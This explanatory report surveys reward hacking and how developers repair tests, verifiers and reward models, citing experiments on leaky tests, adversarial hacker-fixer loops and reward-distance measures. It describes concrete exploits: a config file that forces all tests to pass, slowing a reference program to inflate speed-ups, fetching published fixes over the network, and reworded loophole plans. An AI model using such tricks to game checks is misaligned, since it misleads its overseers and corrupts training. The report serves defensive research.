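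A model can pass an over-strict test if it remembers the project's later code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. To pass the tests for one of them, a solution needed a parameter that the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the Django version that introduced it. If developers used such tests as a reward, they would reinforce memory of published code as well as problem-solving skill.

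OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to Rajan, OpenAI estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. The benchmark was later repaired, and Rajan attacked the repaired version.

Sometimes the better repair is to change the task description. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, found 1,233 training tasks whose tests required behaviour the issue did not mention. They kept the tests and rewrote the issues to include that behaviour.

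### Attacking and fixing in turn

Checking a repair against one gold patch does little to stop it from rejecting other correct solutions. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked each repair against several solutions, using 102 tasks from Terminal Bench. In each task, a model completes a job on a computer by typing commands, and a program called a verifier checks the result.

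They first moved the verifier to a separate sandbox and copied in only the files it needed from the model's work, so the model could no longer tamper with it directly. Then one copy of GPT-5.6-Luna attacked the verifier with access to its source code, and another copy fixed any weakness the attack exposed. They repeated this for up to 15 rounds because blocking one exploit often leaves others. For example, one task in their earlier audit had accepted three unrelated exploits: fake software packages, a fake running process and a fake program.

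Each repair had to pass three checks:

- A reviewer confirmed that the repair did not weaken the task's real requirements.
- All the known honest solutions still passed.
- A model that had seen neither a solution nor the verifier could still complete the task.

The researchers then tested the result with stronger models that had not been used in the repairs. The table shows Claude Opus 5's results as shares of all attempts.

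| Version of the verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Successful attacks, verifier hidden | Successful attacks, verifier visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate sandbox only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Sandbox and one repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Sandbox and repeated repair, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Sandbox and repeated repair, without checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

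When the attacker could not see the verifier, its success rate fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. The sandbox alone accounted for about 40 of those 58 percentage points. It blocks every attack that depends on altering the verifier, including attacks nobody has thought of, so it generalizes better than a test written for one exploit. The sandbox did little against an attacker who could read the verifier, because that attacker could look for gaps in what the verifier checked.

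The last column shows that many such gaps remained after repeated repair, although they were hard to find without the source code. A model in training normally cannot read the verifier either, but it receives a reward after each attempt and might learn from those rewards what the verifier misses. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, models overfitted to a hidden test when they revised their patches until it passed.

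Without the three checks, fewer attacks succeeded, but honest attempts passed 20 percentage points less often. A verifier can look more secure because it rejects more correct work. Testing a repair on known solutions did not always reveal this problem. In one task, all 11 known solutions passed a proposed repair, but a model's fresh attempt failed because the repair excluded a file that its solution needed.

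Zeng and colleagues attacked the verifiers with models instructed to cheat. They did not train a model on the repaired tasks, so their results do not show how much hacking the repairs would prevent during reinforcement learning.

### Do leaky tests harm training?

Tests that accept wrong answers need not make the trained model much worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One version of the training used the original tests, about three per problem. The other used about a hundred different, automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang ran each version five times, for 400 steps each time, and preregistered the main analysis.

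On problems kept out of training, the models trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

The original tests rewarded some wrong programs. About 15% of the answers they rewarded failed the stronger tests. The share was 45.9% on problems that Zhang had flagged as leaky before training and 2.1% on the others. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded answers that failed the stronger tests and found that 47.6% were wrong. Many of the rest were acceptable programs that the stronger tests had rejected by mistake or that had failed on invalid inputs.

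The way GRPO compares answers may explain why this did so little harm. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem: four are correct, two are wrong but pass the weak tests, and two fail. The average reward is 0.75, so all six passing answers are 0.25 above it. With strong tests, the average is 0.5, so the correct answers are 0.5 above it and the two that passed only the weak tests are 0.5 below.

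In this example, training with the weak tests reinforces the two wrong answers, but no more than the correct ones. The risk is greater when every passing answer is wrong, because training then reinforces only mistakes. This happened in about 12% of the groups that had at least one passing answer.

Zhang also found that the models made the same kinds of mistake before training, and that the share of these mistakes among the rewarded answers did not grow. Longer runs of 800 steps with the two other models showed no growth either, although for one of them the experiment could have missed a moderate increase. The tests seem to have rewarded errors that the models already made, without training them to find new ones.

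Liu and colleagues got a different result on longer tasks. They started with 17,861 training tasks from real software projects, all with tests that distinguished the faulty program from the gold patch. In 5,351 of them, a plausible wrong patch still earned the full reward. The researchers strengthened the tests for 4,909 of these. Each new check had to accept the gold patch and follow from the issue or the software's established public behaviour, which guards against tests tied to the gold patch's code.

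They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of the tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the problems in a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The model trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5%, even after 350 steps.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. All of Liu and colleagues' tasks were known to accept a wrong patch, while Zhang had flagged only 77 of 250 tasks as leaky. Liu and colleagues also used a larger model and allowed up to 100 turns per attempt, which gives a model more ways to go wrong. However, most of their comparisons used a single training run, so chance may account for part of the difference. They also measured success on a benchmark whose tests accept some wrong patches and reject some correct ones.

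As with monitors, the pattern of errors may matter more than their number. Plesner and colleagues, cited by Zhang, found that random errors in up to 15% of verdicts did little harm to training. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, verifiers that consistently accepted certain wrong answers caused damage ranging from stalled progress to collapse, depending on which errors they made rather than on their overall error rate.

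The weaker tests made training look more successful in both Zhang's experiment and that of Liu and colleagues. In Zhang's experiment, they raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. Liu and colleagues retired a task once the model had solved it in all eight attempts. By step 250, they had retired 40.9% of tasks in the run with the weaker tests and 29.0% in the run with the stronger ones, but the model trained with the stronger tests did better on new problems.

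## Whether repeated patching converges

The best reply to the argument that most reward patches overfit is that a designer who finds that a patched reward is still wrong can patch it again. Training exposes errors that remain in the reward by pushing the policy towards behaviour the reward still overrates. The designer sees this behaviour, rejects it and gains a test that was missing.

In the earlier example with five actions, a designer who had patched only D would patch E next, and the policy would then take A, the best action. More generally, suppose k bad behaviours score above the best one. Then k patches are enough if training always finds the highest-scoring behaviour, the designer always recognizes it as bad, and each patch lowers its score below the best behaviour's and changes nothing else. A patch that lowers the scores of several of the k behaviours at once reduces the number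 of rounds needed.

### What bounds the number of rounds

In program synthesis, which builds programs from specifications, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) uses the same loop. As *CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) describes it, a synthesizer proposes a program that is correct on a small set of inputs, and a verifier checks the program against the specification on every possible input. If the program fails, the verifier returns a failing input as a counterexample, the synthesizer adds it to the set, and the loop repeats.

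Each counterexample rules out at least the program just proposed. If one of N candidates is correct, the loop therefore reaches it after at most N − 1 counterexamples. If none is correct, the loop ends without a program, much as GenProg ended without a patch when Qi and colleagues gave it tests that excluded its bad patches.

The bound can be far lower if the candidates have structure. Suppose the online shop takes orders of 1 to 100 whole euros, and the synthesizer considers only the 100 rules of the form "free delivery from t euros". If it always proposes the middle remaining rule, it needs at most six counterexamples. If it instead fills in a table with a separate entry for each order size, a counterexample corrects one entry and gives no information about the others, so the synthesizer may need 100.

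*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) relates this difference to the teaching dimension, the number of examples a helpful teacher would need to single out any program in the family. The teaching dimension is 2 for the threshold rules, because one order just below the threshold and one exactly at it are enough, and 100 for the table. To identify an arbitrary program in the family, CEGIS needs at least as many counterexamples as the teaching dimension, whatever synthesizer it uses.

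A reward patch that covers only the specific behaviours already rejected is like the table, and it needs one round of patching per exploit. One round may be enough if the patch instead targets a feature that the exploits share, as the threshold rule does.

*Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) points out that the loop may never end when there are infinitely many candidates. If prices can take any value and the correct threshold is 50, a synthesizer could propose 49, then 49.9, then 49.99, and get a new counterexample each time. Always choosing the smallest counterexample does not let CEGIS solve problems it otherwise couldn't. A neural reward model has continuous weights, so in practice it is closer to the infinite case than to the list of 100 rules.

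The larger difference is in the verifier. In CEGIS, the loop stops when the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists. In reward repair, training searches only some of the possible behaviours, and a person or monitor then judges what it found. The repair loop can therefore stop because the reward is good, because training missed an exploit, or because the judge did not recognize one.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a loop with a better source of corrections. An agent acts for the same person in a series of tasks, and whenever it surprises the person by acting suboptimally, the person shows it the optimal policy. The paper proves an upper bound on the number of surprises for any sequence of tasks, and a corresponding lower bound. The person's part of the reward stays the same across tasks, so a correction in one task carries over to the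 next. But someone who could demonstrate the optimal policy whenever the agent went wrong would rarely need a proxy reward.

### A guarantee once the policy settles

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proved a weaker result for their repair method, which in each round compares the newly trained policy with a reference policy. If the trained policy is the same in two successive rounds, then

J(trained policy) ≥ J(reference policy),

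where J is the expected return under the true reward.

The proof measures each run by its regret, which is how far its choices fall short of the best available. In the first of the two rounds, people compare the policy's runs with the reference policy's runs, and the next reward has to agree with their answers. The trained policy is optimal for this reward, so its runs have zero regret under the reward, and the reference policy's runs cannot have less. Because the reward orders every pair as people do, the trained policy's runs also have no more true regret than the reference policy's. Averaging over the runs gives the inequality. The proof requires that the policy has stopped changing, because people would not yet have compared a new policy's runs with the reference policy's.

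| Assumption | How realistic it is |
|---|---|
| The penalties on the correction fade to zero | Matches the method used in the experiments |
| People compare the trained policy only with the reference policy | Matches the experiments |
| Every run starts in the same state | Harmless, since a designer can add an artificial first state |
| People judge runs by regret and never make mistakes, and the learner uses the same model | Unrealistic: the simulated judge compared total rewards and made random errors |
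| The data include every run that either policy can produce, and people compare every pair | Unrealistic in large tasks: the traffic experiment used 19 runs from each policy per round |
| The repaired reward agrees with every answer | Uncertain, and impossible if answers conflict |
| Training finds an optimal policy for each reward | Not guaranteed with neural networks |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that mistakes should be rare at first, when the trained policy is much worse than the reference. This argument weakens as the policy improves and the comparisons become closer. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy ever converges. It could alternate between two exploits if a patch for one restored the other, although keeping all the earlier answers makes this less likely.

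Even if every assumption holds, the final policy may not be optimal. The comparisons only test whether it beats the reference, so in an earlier example repair stopped at an action worth 6 although another was worth 9. In the tomato task, the reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes, and a policy that watered the same number would satisfy the guarantee. The result therefore meets the weakest of the four standards of correctness described earlier.

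Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested their repaired rewards outside the training runs used to repair them. New policies trained from scratch with different random seeds did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. When the researchers trained for longer than they had during repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. A repaired reward that works at one amount of training can therefore fail at a larger one. The researchers recommend training for the same number of steps as during repair, which avoids this problem but gives up any gains longer training might have brought.

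### Four rounds of human feedback

Language model developers often repeat the cycle of collecting preferences, fitting a reward model and training a policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this repetition reduces overoptimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters on reward models with 70 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges and supplied the "true" scores. In each of four rounds, they collected preferences on the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions.

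At the same large distance from the starting model, policies had negative true scores after the first round but positive ones after the fourth. The gap between the learned and true rewards narrowed with each round, but the gains diminished after the third. Some overoptimization remained no matter how the researchers combined the data, reward models and policies. In every round, the two rewards began to diverge again once the policy had moved well beyond the responses in the data.

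Pooling the preferences from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as the first round's, so part of the benefit may come from having more data. But reward models trained on only the newest preferences also did much better than in the first round, which suggests that fresh examples of the current policy's behaviour help even without a larger dataset.

Fixing the reward did not always fix the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting each round from the original model. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its responses had become less varied, so later training had fewer good ones to reinforce.

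Ahmed and colleagues found that overfitting increased when models repeatedly revised code against a generated test. That loop reused mostly the same evidence, whereas each round of human feedback adds new comparisons. However, four rounds are too few to show where the results finally level off, and the simulated judge always applied the same standard. If human judges shared a blind spot, they would not provide counterexamples for it in any round.

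### One hundred rounds of new rules

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment with a less encouraging result. The paper introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before lawmakers, courts or companies closed known loopholes, and the other 40 contain planted loopholes.

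A language model reads the rules and scoring criteria and writes a plan. A second model simulates the plan's consequences and scores them. Nobody asks the first model to find loopholes. When a plan exploits one, a language model writes a new rule against it, and later plans that break the rule receive no reward. In the 32 historical systems, reinforcement learning rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed.

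Most runs lasted ten rounds, but the researchers extended five of them to 100.

| Rule system | Distinct loopholes found | Rules at the end | Training step with the highest score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
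| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The model found loopholes throughout the 100 rounds. Scores usually peaked early, so the new rules reduced the gains from exploitation, but many later plans used the same mechanism, reworded to comply with the rules. Liu, Mou and colleagues attribute this to rules that addressed the visible wording of the score but left the mechanism intact.

In the drug patent system, which is based on a US law about generic medicines, a manufacturer could, for example, delay a cheaper rival by suing it repeatedly, because each suit could put the rival's approval on hold for 30 months. The first rule added allowed only one such delay per rival, as Congress did in 2003. The next rules limited payments to rivals for staying off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later rules restricted the extra protection a manufacturer could gain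 by reformulating an old drug, a change Congress has considered but not passed. Each rule closed one way to delay competition, but delaying it remained profitable.

The training set-up continued to encourage new exploits. The scoring criteria never changed, and the reward depended partly on how a plan ranked among others written in the same round. The best plan that complied with the rules therefore earned a reward even if it scored far below earlier plans.

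Larger penalties did not solve the problem either. The researchers multiplied the negative terms in the scoring criteria by factors from 0 to 20. In a social media system, for example, a factor of 20 would raise the penalty for a suspended account from 100 points to 2,000. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found. A plan that avoids every listed penalty scores the same however large the penalties are, as does a hack in a monitor's blind spot.

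These results may overstate how poorly repeated patching works. A language model classified plans as loopholes, and although its labels agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 test pairs, it could match broad plans too readily. For example, it matched one airline plan to nine of the ten real amendments. The pass rates of zero, on the other hand, may make patching look better than it is, because the loop did not check whether the accumulated rules had come to exclude almost every plan, including honest ones.

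### Searching for exploits before training

Developers can also run the loop before training, with a model that attacks the environment on purpose. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes this for coding tasks based on public software projects. In early experiments, models often found the published fix for a bug instead of working out their own. They installed a newer release and read its source, downloaded the corrected file, copied the whole project, or read the developers' discussion of the bug.

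All these routes depend on network access, so cutting it off blocks them all. Xiaomi also deleted later versions from each project's history, along with caches and build files that might contain the answer. An attacking agent, guided by examples of known exploits, then searched the cleaned environments and found many routes that had not appeared in earlier training. The developers closed these routes and ran the agent again, repeating the process for several rounds until it could not exploit any of the environments.

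Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the training that followed. Each training step included about 25,000 attempts, so there could still have been up to 500 confirmed hacks per step. Screening alone cannot explain the low rate, because on most coding tasks a grader also cancelled the reward for any hack it confirmed. The rate excludes hacks that the audits missed.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how well such a loop generalizes. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash attacked a verifier and another patched it, and each patch had to let an honest solution pass. The researchers then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack the patched verifier with and without instructions for other teams' published exploits.

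| Benchmark | Published exploits that succeed, before and after | Unaided attacks that succeed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 62% → 0% | 76% → 0% |
| Terminal Bench, 77 tasks | 50% → 39% | 39% → 17% |

KernelBench asks a model to write fast code for graphics processors, and the 100 tasks in the experiment all use the same verifier. A patch that blocks an exploit in one task can therefore protect the rest. By the end, every line of the verifier for the first task came from patches written for 13 other tasks. Terminal Bench tasks have more varied checks, so more of the weaknesses have to be found one at a time. However, the KernelBench patches also blocked a legitimate way of compiling code, which went unnoticed because the reference solutions did not use it.

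Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, also report fast progress where many tasks share a flaw. They chose four benchmarks without what they call fatal design flaws, and their tool, BenchJack, reduced the share of hackable tasks on them from nearly 100% to under 10%. On two of the four, it needed at most three rounds to remove every exploit it could find. One exploit they describe, for SWE-bench, is a nine-line configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that changes every test result to a pass. One repair to how the benchmark handles such files would stop this exploit in every task.

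Progress was slower where each task had its own grading criteria. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), a language model scored answers against the task's written rubric, and an adversary looked for bad answers that scored well. After the first round of patches, the adversary found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84%. A second round patched those 247. The two rounds account for all 540 cases in the run, so it is unknown how many would have survived a third.

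Adding these repair rounds still raised the trained model's accuracy from 50.6% to 53.3%, and from 37.0% to 42.7% on difficult tasks. In an earlier screening stage, rewriting the rubrics reduced how much exploits outscored honest answers on average, from 0.43 to 0.01. A patch can therefore make a reward more useful for training even if the reward remains vulnerable to new attacks.

### Why some loops did better

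| Loop | What a patch could change | Who or what wrote the patch | How exploits were found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated human feedback | The whole learned reward | A learning algorithm, from new preferences | Responses from the latest policy | Overoptimization shrank, with smaller gains after three rounds |
| SocioHack | A list of rules, with the scoring fixed | A language model | Reinforcement learning | Loopholes accumulated for 100 rounds |
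| MiMo-V2.6 | Files, project history and network access | The developers | An attacking agent, then audits during training | No exploit found before training, under 2% confirmed hacks during it |
| KernelBench | One verifier for all tasks | A language model | Attacks by a model that could read the verifier | No attack in the final tests succeeded |

A language model wrote the patches in both SocioHack and KernelBench, so who wrote them cannot alone explain the difference. What a patch could change seems to matter more, because a KernelBench patch could remove the weakness that made an exploit work, whereas a SocioHack rule could only forbid a way of using it. The tasks also differ, since cheating is easier to define on a speed test than in a patent dispute. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

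Whether patching converges also depends on the kind of hack. Some hacks are intricate, such as a precise series of moves that triggers a bug in one game. They resemble overfitting because they depend on details of one environment and rarely work elsewhere. A narrow patch can remove such a hack, though a complex environment may contain many others. Other hacks are simple to describe, such as "find where the answer is stored". A policy can apply that strategy in thousands of environments, and if a patch blocks one route to the answer, the policy can try another.

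Patching case by case is therefore weakest against simple hacks, particularly as models get better at finding new ways to hack. But simple hacks are also the most likely to share a cause that a single patch can remove, as when Xiaomi cut off network access. In the drug patent system, the shared cause was the profit from delay, which no rule in the loop could remove.

### What "no exploit found" is worth

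A failed search is evidence about a particular attacker with a particular number of attempts. If an exploit succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

P(n attempts all miss it) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

Zhong and colleagues end their loop for a task after three failed attacks in a row and describe the task as robust against the current attacker. If each attempt had a 1% chance of finding an exploit, three independent attempts would miss it about 97% of the time. A training run that made 1,000 such attempts would miss it only 0.004% of the time, and after the first success, training would make the exploit more likely. Three attempts are still few, even though the attacker in the loop can learn from earlier failures, which means its attempts are not fully independent.

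Giving an attacker more information can expose flaws that extra attempts miss. KernelBench calculates speed-up by dividing the running time of a reference program by that of the model's program. On one task, an attacker that could read the verifier found that it could raise this ratio by slowing down the reference, and obtained a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by attackers that could not read the verifier found this trick. Those 49 failures alone support only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that such attackers succeed in less than about 6% of attempts.

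A patching loop can end too early even when the attacker can read the verifier. Zeng and colleagues stopped their loop when this attacker failed or the rounds ran out, but a stronger model without that access then succeeded in 12.1% of its attacks. A mistaken judge can also end the loop too early, as when the judge in Rajan's early run accepted repairs that did not work.

After its clean result, Xiaomi continued to audit attempts during training, because a changing policy might discover shortcuts that the attacking agent had missed. It used the findings to repair the environments further.

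## How to check a reward patch

A designer stops patching when a check finds nothing wrong, so any flaw the check misses stays in the reward. Designers have five main checks for a patched reward, and an overfitting patch can pass any one of them.

| Check | What it samples | What supplies the verdict | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out preferences | Pairs of behaviours kept out of the fitting | People, or a model that stands in for them | Rare behaviour that training later makes common |
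| Reward distance | Transitions from a chosen distribution | The true reward | Errors on transitions that the distribution rarely includes |
| Retraining | Policies from new random seeds or longer runs | The true reward in simulations, people elsewhere | Exploits that take even more training to find |
| Another learning algorithm | Policies from other algorithms and settings | The true reward in simulations, people elsewhere | Faults that none of the algorithms tried can reach |
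| Adversarial search | High-scoring behaviour that an attacker finds | A person or a model | Good behaviour that the patch scores too low |

### Held-out preferences

Designers can set some human comparisons aside, fit the patch to the rest, and measure the patch's accuracy as the share of held-out pairs that the patched reward ranks as people did. This accuracy depends heavily on where the pairs come from.

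In the earlier example with five actions, suppose the held-out pairs come from a policy that takes A 40% of the time, B 30%, C 20%, D 9.9% and E 0.1%. Suppose also that people always prefer the action with the higher true reward. The three patches score as follows on pairs that show two different actions.

| Patch | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Action with the highest patched reward | True reward of that action |
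|---|---|---|---|
| −15 from D | 94.1% | E | 1 |
| −15 from D and E | 94.3% | A | 10 |
| −15 from A, D and E | 25.8% | B | 6 |

The incomplete fix is almost as accurate as the patch that leads to the best action, because its overrating of E shows up in only about one pair in 390. The third patch gets most pairs wrong because A is common, yet it leads to a better policy than the incomplete fix. Testing on held-out pairs like these easily detects a regression in common behaviour but barely detects an incomplete fix in rare behaviour.

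Experiments with language models show a similar gap between accuracy and results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to score one good response above three worse ones. The researchers first had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from a fixed language model. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the chosen responses well, with a correlation of 0.87.

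They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The benchmark was mainly useful for identifying the weakest reward models. Those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, provided they suited the policy. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

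*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and used each to train the same policy. The training reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

A reward model can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. For example, when a user is upset about a failed presentation, a reward model might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because it contains a bulleted list. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B both write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one benchmark, those reasons did not match the reference explanation in 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

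Rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make this worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B that way, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%.

Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policy's performance, while the share of verdicts that were right for the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. The test covered only a handful of reward models, and their accuracies fell in a narrow range, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. The same model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

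Training can even turn out worse with a more accurate judge. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer science questions, using judges that decided whether each answer met each criterion in a written rubric. Four judges were probes, which read the verdict from a language model's internal activity, and one wrote its verdict out. The table shows how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, and the score GPT-4o gave the policy trained with that judge. Both scales run from 0 to 1, and the policy scored 0.232 before training.

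| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | **0.643** |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | **0.864** | 0.506 |
| Written verdict, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Training with the judge that had the highest agreement produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes scored so many answers near the maximum reward that GRPO, which learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, had little difference to learn from. If so, the problem was a weak training signal, not an exploit. The experiment covers one policy model and one kind of task.

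*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* points out that training applies a reward model only to the current policy's own outputs. Designers can therefore collect held-out comparisons from policies trained on the patched reward, and collect more as those policies change.

### Distance from the true reward

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) argues that judging a reward by the policy it produces has two weaknesses. A bad policy may result from a bad reward or from training that failed to optimize a good one, and a reward that works in one environment may encourage very different behaviour in another. The paper's measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two reward functions without training a policy.

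EPIC first removes potential shaping, the kind of bonus that never changes how policies rank. It replaces each reward R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A drawn at random from chosen distributions. The averages cancel any shaping in R. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen distribution of transitions:

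distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The EPIC distance runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 for two rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant, or a positive scaling factor. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this makes EPIC a pseudometric, meaning that the distance between numerically different rewards can be 0.

In the five-action example, the agent makes only one choice, so the first step subtracts the same number from every action and doesn't change the correlation. The distances from the true reward depend on how much weight each action gets.

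| Patch | Equal weight for each action | Weights from the policy that supplied the held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| −15 from D | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| −15 from D and E | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| −15 from A, D and E | 0.88 | 0.93 |

With equal weights, EPIC clearly separates the incomplete fix from the patch to D and E, but with the policy's weights it barely distinguishes them because E hardly counts. Gleave and colleagues found EPIC less sensitive to the choice of weights than the other measures they tested, though the choice can still matter. They also proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return is lost under one by following the optimal policy for the other, even if the environment's dynamics change.

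Spreading the weight more widely could instead give a patch a large distance because of transitions that no policy will ever produce. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

Measuring a patch's error this way requires the true reward, which is the main obstacle for designers. STARC, a later family of measures that also standardizes two rewards before comparing them, has the same requirement. Both are therefore most useful for testing repair methods in simulators.

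Designers who don't know the true reward can still compare two patches fitted to separate halves of the feedback. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if the patches are 0.6 apart, at least one is 0.3 or more from the true reward. If they are close together, they may both be right or share the same error.

### Training new policies on the patched reward

The policy trained during reward learning may behave well even if a new policy trained on the final reward would not. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them from scratch.

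One of their tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated robot learns to run. They learned rewards from simulated preferences and kept the number of comparisons fixed while varying how long the original policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each length, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. When the original policies trained longer, they did better, but the new policies did worse.

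A likely explanation is that the reward model had little evidence about how to score the clumsy movements of an untrained policy, because most of the clips compared in an 8-million-step run showed the robot already running well. The original policy had passed through that clumsy stage earlier, while training on previous versions of the reward.

In a second task, the agent had to stay in the inner of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the outer room, and some learned rewards were mistakenly very high there. New policies trained on a single reward network did much better than the original in some runs and earned almost nothing in others. With an average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly affected the original policies, so a designer who looked only at those would have missed the difference.

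Both tasks are simple, and longer original training did not noticeably increase the failures in the two-room task. But the experiments show that retraining can expose errors in behaviour that the original policy no longer produces.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the retraining tests described earlier with three seeds in each of three tasks. All three repaired rewards could be used to train good new policies, but the insulin reward failed after substantially more training than was used in the repair.

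A designer who retrained for the original number of steps would have seen nothing wrong with the insulin reward. Three seeds are also too few to find a problem reliably. If one seed in five led to a bad policy, a test with three seeds would miss the problem 51% of the time, and a test with ten would miss it 11% of the time.

The true reward revealed the deterioration in the insulin task. Outside a simulator, designers would have to save policies at intervals during a long run and ask people to compare them with earlier ones or with the reference policy.

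### Trying another learning algorithm

Retraining with the same algorithm cannot show whether a reward works only with that algorithm. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats an alternative with the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of algorithms and settings.

Their test task is a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scores a point for each step it is not hungry, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty.

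The researchers tried 5,196 such rewards with one algorithm, Q-learning, and ranked them by the points the agents scored. Then they changed one setting at a time and ranked the rewards again. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated. Changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11.

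They also tested 107 expert-written rewards with four algorithms. The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With one reward, DDQN averaged about 232,000 points over training, while A2C averaged 107.

The 30 experts had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and they tried about four rewards on average. Nearly all worked by trial and error. The researchers then tested each expert's rewards with three standard algorithms. Of the 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted. One had abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 points with DDQN for one that scored 1,031.

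The 68% figure depends on a broad definition of overfitting. The researchers counted a reward as overfitted if any of the expert's earlier rewards did much better with even one of the three algorithms, so an expert's final choice could count as overfitted even if it was the best with the other two.

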